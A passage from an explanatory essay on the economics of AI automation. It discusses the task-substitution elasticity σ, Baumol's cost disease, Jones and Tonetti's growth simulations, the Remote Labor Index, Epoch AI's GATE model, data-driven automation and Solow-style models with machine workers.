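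$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

| σ | Output with five tasks free | Output with nine tasks free |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Most of the gain comes late. At σ = 0.5, automating the first five of the ten tasks multiplies output by 4, and automating the next four multiplies it by another 25. Once AI does all ten tasks for free, output has no limit at any σ.

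Output also depends on workers moving to the remaining tasks. If they could not learn those tasks and stopped working, output at σ = 0.5 would only double with five tasks free, and reach 10 with nine.

### Baumol's cost disease

Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has grown, or they would leave for other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

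When σ is below 1, people don't cut back much on work that has become relatively expensive, so it takes up a growing share of their spending. Suppose workers in the ten-task economy get 5 percent better every year at five of the tasks and never improve at the other five. At first, half of all spending goes to the improving tasks, and output grows by 2.5 percent a year. After fifty years, the improving tasks receive 23 percent of spending and growth is 1.1 percent. After a hundred years, 92 percent of workers do the tasks that never improve, and growth is 0.4 percent, even though workers still get 5 percent better each year at the other five. Aghion and colleagues conclude that "what is essential and yet hard to improve" may constrain growth.

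Computers have followed this pattern in recent decades. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti show that the share of American business income paid for the use of computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. They take this as a sign that σ is below 1. However, the share rose in the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper quickly, probably because firms were using them for more tasks. The figures combine the effects of falling prices and wider use, so economists can't use them to determine how far below 1 σ is.

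Weak links might also explain why the long-run growth rate has been so steady. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, notes that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, even as electricity, cars and the internet spread. Jones allows for a more pessimistic reading, in which each great invention only kept growth from slowing and AI will do the same.

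### Free software and free office work

Jones often uses software as an example. Americans spend about 2 percent of GDP on it. If AI made software free and unlimited, Jones and Tonetti calculate that GDP would rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

where s is the share of GDP that goes on the tasks that become free. With s at 0.02 and σ at 0.5, the United States would be about 2 percent richer. The gain would be 0.7 percent if σ were 0.25 and 6 percent if it were 0.75.

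The calculation assumes that software will do only the tasks it does today. Most people who expect a lot from AI programmers expect them to write software for other tasks, so the 2 percent figure covers less than it seems to.

Jones and Tonetti then apply the formula to all office work, which they put at a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, making office work free raises GDP by about 19 percent (they report 18). This formula gives a smaller gain than the one for the ten-task economy because it assumes nobody changes jobs. If the former office workers all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48 percent, even with no extra machines.

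Conversable Economist quotes another of Jones's calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, here 50 percent of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.5, GDP would double.

### How much growth came from automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* is the most detailed attempt to measure weak links in real data. Jones and Tonetti start with a task model in which σ is 0.3 and productivity can grow for several reasons. Machines may get better at their tasks, people may get better at theirs, or something else may change, such as the quality of products. Official statistics don't separate these. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti do it in four steps:

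1. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year. From labour productivity and the labour share, they calculate that the effective contribution of an hour's work grew by 2.3 percent a year. To match the TFP figure, the effective contribution of a unit of capital must have fallen by 1.0 percent a year. Machines did not get worse. They took over more tasks, which spread capital more thinly and let workers concentrate on fewer tasks.
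2. The share of tasks that machines do rose from 33 to 81 percent, which means that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In the model, concentrating workers on fewer tasks raises their effective contribution by 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year.
3. This is slightly more than the whole 2.3 percent. People getting better at their tasks, plus all other sources of growth, therefore contributed at most −0.1 percent a year.
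4. Improvements in machines have to explain the remaining 1.3 points of TFP growth. Capital received only about 35 percent of income, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

The "at most" and "at least" depend on the assumption that the tasks machines took over had used at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as complicated mathematics, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

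They then work out what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but taken on no new tasks after 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of reaching 42 percent, and further improvements would have added almost nothing. TFP growth would have been 87 percent lower. The table gives the share of TFP growth that each industry would have lost, for three values of σ.

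| Industry (year in which automation stops) | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private business (1950) | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture (1950) | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Motor vehicles (1987) | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Retail trade (1987) | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Software and publishing (1987) | 25% | 50% | 95% |
| Computers (1987) | 14% | 20% | 30% |

A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen.

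The second step is the least reliable. No statistical agency recorded which tasks machines were doing in 1957, and Jones and Tonetti decided that using research assistants would take too much work. They instead used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, it listed 100 or more essential tasks, such as engine assembly, that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task by each decade, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates, counting every task equally. In the instructions they print for the car industry, they ask the tool to consider how many farms had automated the task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version.

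In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would change. In that version, stopping automation in 1950 removed essentially all later TFP growth, and machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people across all industries. By March, the gap in improvement rates was about 3 points. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to get margins of error.

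If the true automation rate was half the AI tool's estimate, machines need only have improved 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people in private business, instead of 3.6. Jones and Tonetti don't report the lost growth for this case, but their formula would guarantee a loss of no more than about 3 percent of TFP growth. The 87 percent figure therefore depends on how accurately the tool estimated when machines took over each task.

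### Two simulations of the future

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, and new ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5 percent better at their own tasks each year, a figure they chose by introspection.

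In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 points a year faster than people. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

| | AI continues the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 2.0% at the start, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at the start, over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
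| Income per person, relative to steady growth | 13% higher in 2060 | infinite shortly before 2060 |

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with three long-run endings, in which machines eventually do every task, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or people's share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. In the slow simulation, the choice of ending makes no visible difference for 75 years, because people still have plenty of other tasks to do. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but if people keep 3 percent of tasks, it eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the fast simulation, income never becomes infinite if people keep 3 percent of tasks.

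The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at about twice the actual rate. Starting from the actual rate would make its date of around 2060 later.

In the ending where people's share shrinks toward zero, growth either settles at a high rate or explodes, depending on how strongly automation feeds back into research. Jones and Tonetti approximate the strength of this feedback by

$$\frac{0.5 + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}}{3}$$

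where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and 3 is the economy's initial growth rate in percent, including population growth. Growth settles if the result is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. With x at 1.7 and σ at 0.3 the result is 0.98, and their more exact value is 0.95, which implies growth of 19 percent a year in the very long run.

The approximate feedback strength rises above 1 when σ rises above 0.32. Nobody knows σ nearly that precisely, so the historical data can't settle whether growth would eventually explode. The answer hardly matters for this century, because with σ at 0.5 the feedback strength is 1.3, and Jones and Tonetti's rough formula puts the explosion about 170 years away.

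Newer figures are a little higher. Slides from May 2026, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), give an income gain of 15 percent for 2060, compared with 13 percent in the March version and 19 percent in the January version. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, cites a later version of the paper in which σ is 0.2 and growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fast simulation, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere". A lower σ alone would slow growth, so other inputs presumably changed too.

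### The evidence on σ

Jones and Tonetti support their value of 0.3 for σ with studies of how easily firms switch between capital and labour. A 2022 review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues puts the average elasticity at 0.3, Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. When wages rise, firms use more of the tasks that machines already do and also give machines new tasks. The elasticity between capital and labour reflects both responses, while σ reflects only the first, so Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits for σ.

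Other economists have estimated elasticities above 1 between capital and labour. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) arrived at about 1.25 because the labour share fell further in countries where the price of investment goods fell faster. This doesn't establish that σ is above 1, which would rule out weak links, because automation can produce such an estimate even when tasks are strong complements.

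Suppose machines do five of ten tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, and the cost of machine work falls by half relative to human work. If machines keep the same five tasks, capital's share of income falls from 50 to 41 percent. If the lower cost also leads firms to automate two more tasks, capital's share rises to 62 percent. In the second case, an economist who saw only the prices and income shares would calculate an elasticity between capital and labor of 1.7, even though σ is still 0.5.

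Elasticities between groups of workers differ from elasticities between tasks. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy (1992) estimated an elasticity of about 1.4 between American workers with college and high-school educations. Many jobs are open to both groups, so an employer can replace one with the other without changing the mix of tasks. Humlum's estimate between groups of occupations, the source of the 0.5 in Korinek and colleagues' model, is closer to an elasticity between tasks, but the groups are still too broad.

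Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between sectors depend on how economists define a sector. Berthold Herrendorf, Richard Rogerson and Ákos Valentinyi (2013) studied American spending on agriculture, manufacturing and services. They found an elasticity of about 0.85 when they measured households' final purchases, and close to zero when they measured the value each sector adds. For example, the first method counts a restaurant meal entirely as services, while the second counts part of it as agriculture.

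None of these studies measures substitution between individual tasks. There is fairly good evidence that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between broad kinds of work is below 1, but its exact value is uncertain, and the effect of automation on GDP depends heavily on it. If office work is a third of GDP and nobody changes jobs, making that work free raises GDP by 11 percent when σ is 0.2 and by 238 percent when σ is 0.75.

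### Objections about the date

Many critics accept that weak links limit growth but expect AI to overcome them sooner. In Jones and Tonetti's model, one stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would aim their research at the weak links because the rewards there are largest.

The ten-task economy shows how large these rewards could get. At the start, a 1 percent improvement in one task raises output by 0.1 percent. Once the other nine tasks are free, the same improvement raises output by 1 percent. Output is also 100 times larger by then, so the improvement adds 1,000 times as much output as it did at the start.

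But a large reward doesn't make a problem easy. Jones's example is the self-driving car, which has taken more than twenty years since driverless cars raced across the desert in 2005 in a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, even though the commercial value of automating driving was obvious. Coey's criticism of the model is still fair, because researchers in it cannot respond to a bottleneck. Allowing them to respond would bring forward the date at which machines take over the remaining tasks, but it would not remove the limit if some tasks are impossible to automate.

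Coey also notes that the model can't represent AI improving itself, because it treats AI research like any other research. Even if the model could represent this, AI research might have weak links of its own.

McCluskey disagrees with Jones and Tonetti almost entirely about timing. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that they think people will probably do for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. General-purpose robots would do the physical work. He points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

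That is a good reason not to treat the historical automation rate as a forecast. His own date needs more support. It relies partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete. He argues that the same trend will hold for physical work, and that robots now need mostly ordinary hardware engineering. He also says that his assumptions should produce his growth rate in Jones's model, but he reports no calculation that shows this. Robots that can do any job in 2030 would raise output only as fast as people, or other robots, could build more of them.

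### Objections about the limit

The limit itself changes only if machines can do every task, if people keep improving at the tasks they still do, or if σ rises to at least 1.

Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, to the model as a third input alongside people and ordinary capital. In the simulations, the slow improvement of human labour is what mainly holds back output. Digital workers would remove this limit, but only in the tasks they can do. Physical work would still limit output if they could do only office work, but not if they also controlled robots that could do the rest.

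Other inputs may then limit output. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and McCluskey expects energy to limit growth after 2030. If land and natural resources received 5 percent of national income and σ were 0.5, making everything else free would raise output at most 20-fold.

AI could also help people with the tasks that only they can do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better machines don't make people better at their own tasks. Coey argues that many bottleneck tasks may need both a person and a machine. With nine of the ten tasks free, a tool that doubled what people could do in the tenth would double total output, so the limit on output would keep rising as long as the tools improved. Jones and Tonetti defend their low figure for human improvement by asking how much better a graduate today is at writing essays than one in 1950, with neither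 using a computer. This comparison fits their definition of labour productivity, but it excludes the help from machines that Coey describes.

Coey doubts that the parameters the model treats as constant will stay the same once AI is widespread. Coey's examples come from the part of the model that describes research, but the elasticity, σ, may change too. When a task becomes very expensive relative to others, firms have a reason to redesign their products to need less of it. Furniture companies, for instance, avoid paying for assembly by selling flat packs. If enough products changed this way, σ could rise above 1, and unautomated tasks would no longer limit output. Estimates of σ from ordinary price changes can't rule this out.

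Households may, however, keep wanting things that only people can supply. Jones gives arts, music and sports as examples, and Korinek and Suh's "nostalgic jobs" are a similar idea. No invention can remove this kind of weak link, because customers want a person to do the work. If σ between these services and everything else is below 1, these services eventually take up nearly all household spending, and the limit on output is permanent.

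A shortage of kindergarten teachers would limit what households consume, but it need not slow the production of machines. McCluskey similarly says that some care work and sport may stay human without holding back industrial expansion. Jones and Tonetti's model can't separate consumption from machine production because it has a single product, which is used for consumption, investment and research. In their model, a shortage of kindergarten teachers therefore also slows the building of computers.

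## Whether AI capability is assumed or explained

A forecast of when machines will take over some kind of work combines three quantities: what AI can do (capability), how much of that people use it for (adoption), and how much cheaper each use makes the work (gain per use). Suppose an AI system can review 80 percent of a law firm's contracts, the firm uses it for a quarter of those, and each use halves the cost. The firm saves 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 10 percent of its reviewing costs. If a better system could review every contract and the firm still used it for a quarter of them, the firm would save 12.5 percent. If the firm used the present system wherever it could, it would save 40 percent.

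Most economists fix AI capability before the calculation starts. They permanently divide tasks between humans and machines, rate each task once, or assume that capability follows a curve. A few newer models instead make capability depend on what people in the model invest or produce.

### A permanent line between tasks

In the 2003 model by Autor and colleagues, computers do routine tasks and never learn to do nonroutine ones. The reasoning draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. Drivers, for example, can't list all the rules they follow when they turn across oncoming traffic, so nobody can program a computer to follow them.

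Several predictions made on this basis soon failed, as Susskind (2017) shows in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*. An early driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 article. In 2013, Autor and David Dorn listed taking orders and waiting at tables as tasks machines could not do, and later that year two American restaurant chains announced they were installing 100,000 tablets for ordering and paying. In 2015, Autor gave identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse as another such task, and an app could do it by the end of that year. The restaurant example is weaker than the other two, because a tablet lets customers do part of the waiter's job themselves.

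Some economists kept the distinction and argued that these tasks had been more routine than they seemed. In their view, machine learning extracts the unspoken rules from examples of people at work. Susskind objects that machines often follow rules no person uses. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by evaluating 200 million moves a second, and a system for diagnosing skin cancer searches 129,450 past cases for similarities. If machines don't have to copy people, a job may be automated even when the people who do it can't explain how.

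Susskind instead asks whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that somebody can write a routine for a machine to do it, by whatever method. This definition is safer, but economists can't use it to tell in advance which tasks will qualify. Autor and colleagues had written that their boundary applied "at present", but their equations left out this caveat, and later modellers who adopted the distinction mostly treated it as a fixed limit.

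### Ratings from a single date

Exposure ratings replace the permanent line with a separate judgement about each task. The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which Acemoglu used, are the best known. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) describes another set covering more than 900 American occupations. Its creators examined 13 of 39 kinds of work activity and assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale. They expected AI to replace workers in jobs where at least half the tasks were exposed, and to help workers in jobs where 10 to 49 percent were. They left out outdoor and physical jobs. By this method, about two-thirds of jobs are exposed to some degree, and AI could replace up to a quarter of current work.

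The cut-off at level 4 describes AI at a particular date, and so do the ratings that Acemoglu and the OECD economists keep fixed for ten years.

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly a measurement of AI can go out of date. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An AI agent, a system that works through many steps on its own, attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with a professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

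In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By mid-2026 the record was 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. An economic model that fixed capability at the October 2025 score would have understated it by a factor of 16 after thirteen months.

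The index probably makes progress look more sudden than it was, because an agent gets no credit for a project that is nearly good enough. If every project had ten steps and the agent had to get them all right, the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent would mean that its success rate per step rose from 69 to 92 percent. A client who wants to replace the freelancer needs the whole project to be acceptable, but a freelancer who checks each step could have used the earlier agent too. Some of the improvement also came from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports testing newer models with stronger scaffolding.

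Exposure ratings should go out of date more slowly than test scores, because they also allow for software that people might later build on the AI available when the ratings were made.

### Curves for capability and adoption

Modellers can avoid a fixed rating by assuming that capability rises over time. Korinek and colleagues use an S-shaped curve,

$$m_t = \frac{\bar{m}}{1 + e^{-\kappa (t - t_m)}}$$

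where m is the share of work that AI can affect, κ sets the speed and t_m is the date when the curve is halfway up. The ceiling, m̄, is 62.4 percent, which covers all cognitive work and no physical work. Two points determine the rest of the curve, one in mid-2026 and one at the start of 2030.

The mid-2026 value, 14 percent, comes from data on how people use Claude. It is the share of work time spent on tasks for which people use Claude significantly, with uses where Claude only assists counted at half weight. This share measures adoption, but the model uses it to represent capability, so a task that AI could do counts as zero if hardly anyone uses AI for it. Korinek and colleagues call the figure conservative. They then multiply it by a separate adoption rate of 10 percent, so they may be counting low adoption twice.

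The 2030 values of 20, 30 and 50 percent span the range of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The curve rises over time, but the modellers chose its end point using ratings based on the AI of 2023.

Korinek and colleagues model adoption with its own S-shaped curve. Adoption here means the share of the work AI can affect for which people use it. In late 2025, the American firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers, but most used it for only a few tasks, so the curve starts at 10 percent. Adoption is assumed to reach 20 percent by 2030 in the modest scenario, 40 percent in the substantial one and 60 percent in the extreme one. The extreme scenario reaches 50 percent in mid-2029. If the other two curves continued past 2030, the substantial scenario would reach 50 percent in late 2030 and the modest one at about the end of 2035.

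All three are fast by historical standards. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* assumes that productivity booms start about twenty years after a breakthrough, when about half of businesses have adopted it. That would be 2042, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Korinek and colleagues note that language models have spread much faster than earlier technologies, and their 2030 figures are a compromise between these two rates of adoption. A firm can start using a chatbot in a day but may need years to reorganise its work around it.

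Separate curves for capability and adoption can also hide how fast people would have to adopt AI for new tasks. In the extreme scenario, the share of work that AI can affect grows from 14 to 50 percent, so 72 percent of the work it can affect at the end was out of its reach in mid-2026. Even if people always used AI for the 28 percent it could already affect, they would have to use it for 44 percent of the newer work to bring average use to 60 percent. AI would have been able to do some of those newer tasks for only a few months.

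### Capability that investment buys

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, makes AI capability depend on investment. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025, *GATE*) built it at Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. In the model, a single imaginary decision-maker, called a social planner, runs the world economy. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computer hardware, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. The planner foresees the results and chooses these splits to maximise the value people get from consumption over time, counting later consumption for less.

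The first module turns money into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It changes according to

$$\dot{C} = C\,\frac{\dot{S}}{S} - \delta C + I H S$$

where C is effective compute, S is software efficiency, H is the computing power that a dollar of hardware provides, and I is spending on new hardware after allowing for bottlenecks in supply. Dots mean change per year. Better software improves every computer already in use, while better hardware improves only new purchases. About 30 percent of the stock wears out each year (δ = 0.3).

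With the default settings, buying in one year new hardware equal to half the existing stock costs 3.75 times as much as buying it gradually, and buying an amount equal to the full stock costs ten times as much.

Software efficiency grows through research:

$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi} R^{\lambda}$$

where R is research spending and θ is a constant. Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 0.14 and φ at 0.32. Doubling the spending then speeds up progress by only 10 percent, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by 20 percent. To keep the pace constant after software has become twice as efficient, the planner has to spend nearly five times as much. For hardware, 1.5 times as much is enough. Both kinds of progress slow down further as they approach assumed physical limits.

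The second module converts effective compute into automation. The share of tasks that AI can do is

$$f = f_0 + (1 - f_0)\,\frac{\log X - \log X_0}{\log X_1 - \log X_0}$$

where X is the effective compute used to train the largest model, with an allowance for what extra computing power at run time can add. Below X₀ the share stays at f₀, which is 10 percent, and above X₁ it is 100 percent. By default X₁ is 10^36.5 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and X₀ is about 10^30.6. Every tenfold increase between the two lets AI do about another 15 percent of tasks.

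The default for X₁ comes from a 2020 study by Ajeya Cotra that used comparisons with biology, such as the computing done by a human brain. Users can set X₁ anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. The table shows how much the largest training run would have to grow from its size at the start of 2025 for three values of X₁, with the other settings at their defaults.

| Compute for full automation (X₁) | Growth before AI can do any new tasks | Growth before AI can do all tasks |
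|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 6 times | 63,000 times |
| 10^36.5 | 230 times | 200 million times |
| 10^41 | 24,000 times | 6 trillion times |

Training determines which tasks AI can do, and running compute determines how much of each it does. Erdil and colleagues measure the amount of AI work on a task in digital workers. Their number is the computing power the planner assigns to the task, divided by the amount needed to match one person, which ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. The economic model starts with 10^28 operations a year for running AI. Once somebody has trained a large enough AI model, that is equal to about 300 million people on a task of middling difficulty but only 10,000 on the hardest. A smaller AI model can sometimes do the same task with more running compute. If its training used a tenth of the usual compute, it needs 100 times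 as much to run.

In the third module, people and digital workers do tasks that combine with ordinary capital to produce output:

$$Y = A\,M^{0.65} K^{0.35}$$

M combines the amounts of all tasks using the ten-task economy's CES formula, but with σ at about 0.6. Making half the tasks free while holding ordinary capital fixed would roughly triple output if all displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, and double it if they all stopped working. Higher output pays for more hardware and research, which in turn raise output.

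### What the planner does with the money

In GATE's default scenario, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* says large gains arrive over roughly a decade, despite the weak links. But these results begin with a burst of spending that never happened. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output, while the default settings put actual spending on computing hardware in 2024 at $200 billion.

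Epoch AI takes the planner's early spending as evidence that the world may be investing far too little in AI. The planner's certainty explains the spending at least as well. In the model, enough computing power is certain to automate everything eventually, while real investors may lose their money. Users can make the planner uncertain, or lower the return it expects from research to reflect that companies capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. The 23 percent figure for 2027 depends on the early spending, so it is not a forecast if that spending doesn't happen.

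The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, praises it for linking AI and investment in one framework. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge its simplifications. The planner sets no wages, prices or interest rates and has no competitors. Displaced workers either all find new tasks immediately or never work again. Tasks lie on a single line from easy to hard, so the planner can change when AI takes over a task but not the order. The model also leaves out robots, which Epoch AI admits software would need to replace people in every task.

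The training runs may also be impractical. Erdil and colleagues cite research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. With the default settings, full automation needs a training run of about 10^34 effective operations. Even if software became 10,000 times as efficient, the run would still take 10^30 actual operations, which is within the range where these delays may become a severe limit.

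### Capability that work produces

Erdil and colleagues also leave out data, which may be hard to get for complicated or physical tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines improve through data. Workers help train their own replacements, because each task they do leaves a record that firms can use to train AI.

Suppose a machine's productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of data about that task. If one automated task has twice as much data as another, machines are 2^η times as productive at it. This makes the task cheaper, so firms use 2^(ση) times as much of it, and it generates new data 2^(ση) times as fast. If σ and η are both 0.5, the task with twice the data gets only 19 percent more new data each year, so the other task gradually catches up. If σ were 3 and η were still 0.5, the task with more data would get 2.8 times as much new data and pull further ahead.

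In general, machines eventually do nearly everything if σ is at most 1/η. If σ is higher, capital can stay concentrated in a few data-rich tasks while people keep doing others permanently. This reverses part of the usual argument about weak links. When tasks are strong complements, firms still need the ones machines do badly, so people keep doing them and producing data about them. Machines then catch up, and wages rise at first but eventually stop growing. If tasks are easy to substitute and automation remains partial, wages keep growing.

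The paper's second version lets data from one task help with another. Bookkeeping records might help AI with tax returns, and data from tax returns might help it with audits. If chains like this connect all tasks, full automation eventually follows, whatever the values of σ and η. Automation may take a long time where the links are weak, and a core of well-connected industries can automate quickly while the rest of the economy still relies on people.

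With a fixed amount of capital, automation slows as it reaches the last tasks, and the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For example, if that share fell in proportion to 1/t and took ten years to reach 10 percent, it would take another ninety years to reach 1 percent. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but so inefficiently that people are cheaper. If firms can instead build more capital, growth becomes explosive, although wages still stagnate.

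### What these models still assume

GATE and *Data-Driven Automation* explain more about capability than the other approaches, but they say less about adoption.

| | What AI can do | Where people use it | Gain per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | ratings from one date | a fixed share of exposed tasks | average of two experiments |
| Korinek and colleagues | assumed curve | assumed curve | assumed straight line |
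| *GATE* | depends on training compute | wherever it pays, at once | depends on running compute |
| *Data-Driven Automation* | any task, however badly at first | wherever it is cheaper, at once | depends on data |

Adoption is immediate in both models, so the only delays come from building computers or collecting data. Neither model includes the time organizations take to adapt, such as a hospital that needs eight years to change its procedures.

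Making capability depend on investment lets an economist ask what happens to AI if chips become more expensive or investors lose confidence, which a curve of capability over time can't show. But Erdil and colleagues had to assume a different curve, one that relates compute to the tasks AI can do. They call the evidence for X₁ highly uncertain and the evidence for the gap between X₀ and X₁ weak. *Data-Driven Automation* similarly assumes that machines keep improving at every task as data accumulate, and that data never go out of date.

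The Remote Labor Index gives a rough check on the first of these curves. With the default settings, AI can do no new tasks until the effective compute of the largest training run has grown 230-fold from the start of 2025. Erdil and colleagues cite trends in which training compute grows tenfold every two years and software efficiency grows by 70 percent a year. At those rates, the first new tasks would arrive around the start of 2028. But by November 2026, AI could complete many freelance projects that it had failed a year earlier. Unless effective compute has grown much faster than those trends, automation starts sooner than the default curve allows. Freelance projects are a small part of the economy, so they can't show how steep the curve should be once automation begins.

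The choice of curve also affects which policies seem useful. If a government limited the size of training runs, AI in GATE would stop gaining new tasks once training runs reached the limit and extra compute for running the AI could add no more. The same law would have no effect in *Data-Driven Automation*, which has no training runs. To slow automation in that model, a government would have to restrict the records that firms keep of their employees' work.

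## AI as capital, and the supply of workers, savings and demand

Most economists count AI as capital and hold the number of workers fixed. Firms can buy more machines, but the country can't quickly get more people, so labour eventually runs short. If a machine can do everything a worker does, firms can add labour by buying machines, and growth then depends on how fast people build machines and how much each machine produces.

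### Why more machines usually stop helping

The blog post *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains diminishing returns with hammers: a third hammer is less useful than the first two, because people have only two hands. Robert Solow's growth model, a standard textbook model since the 1950s, puts the same idea into two equations:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \frac{\dot K}{K} = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

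Each year a share s of output goes into new machines, and a share δ of the existing machines wears out. If labor (L) is fixed, output per machine (Y/K) falls as machines accumulate. Eventually new investment only replaces the machines that wear out, and after that, output grows only if productivity (A) grows.

Now let firms buy machine workers as well as ordinary equipment. Twice the capital then buys twice the equipment and twice the workforce, and under constant returns to scale that doubles output. Output per machine stops falling, and the economy becomes

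$$Y = bK, \qquad \text{growth} = s\,b - \delta$$

where b is what a dollar of capital produces in a year. The table compares the two economies. Both save 25 percent of output and lose 5 percent of their machines each year, α is 0.4, and technology never changes.

| Machines ($bn) | Output with a fixed workforce | Growth of capital | Output if machines can do all work | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
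| 300 | 100 | 3.3% | 100 | 3.3% |
| 600 | 132 | 0.5% | 200 | 3.3% |
| 703 | 141 | 0% | 234 | 3.3% |

The first economy stops growing when output is 41 percent above its starting level. The second grows by 3.3 percent a year for as long as people keep saving.

### How fast an economy of machines could grow

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. They describe b as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. The growth rate depends heavily on it:

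| Yearly output of $1 of capital (b) | Saving 15% | Saving 25% | Saving 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 0% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| $0.50 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| $1.00 | 10% | 20% | 35% |

In Korinek and colleagues' model of the United States, a dollar of capital produces about 29 cents a year. If full automation left that figure unchanged, growth would not be dramatic. Trammell and Korinek's conclusion depends on machine workers being cheap for what they produce, or on technology that keeps making them cheaper. With α at 0.4, halving the price of a machine worker raises b, the annual output per dollar of capital, by about half. If b starts at 50 cents and rises by 2 percent a year, growth increases from 7.5 to 20 percent in 35 years and keeps rising.

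The supply of machine workers could also grow quickly at first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million copies of an AI as capable and efficient as a human brain. The stock of these chips has been doubling about every ten months. At that pace, the number of copies would match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers in about seven years. Without robots, these copies could do only office work.

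Cheap machines aren't strictly necessary for full automation. In a model that Trammell and Korinek base on work by Robin Hanson and Hiroaki Sasaki, firms start building machine workers when

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \text{price of a machine worker}$$

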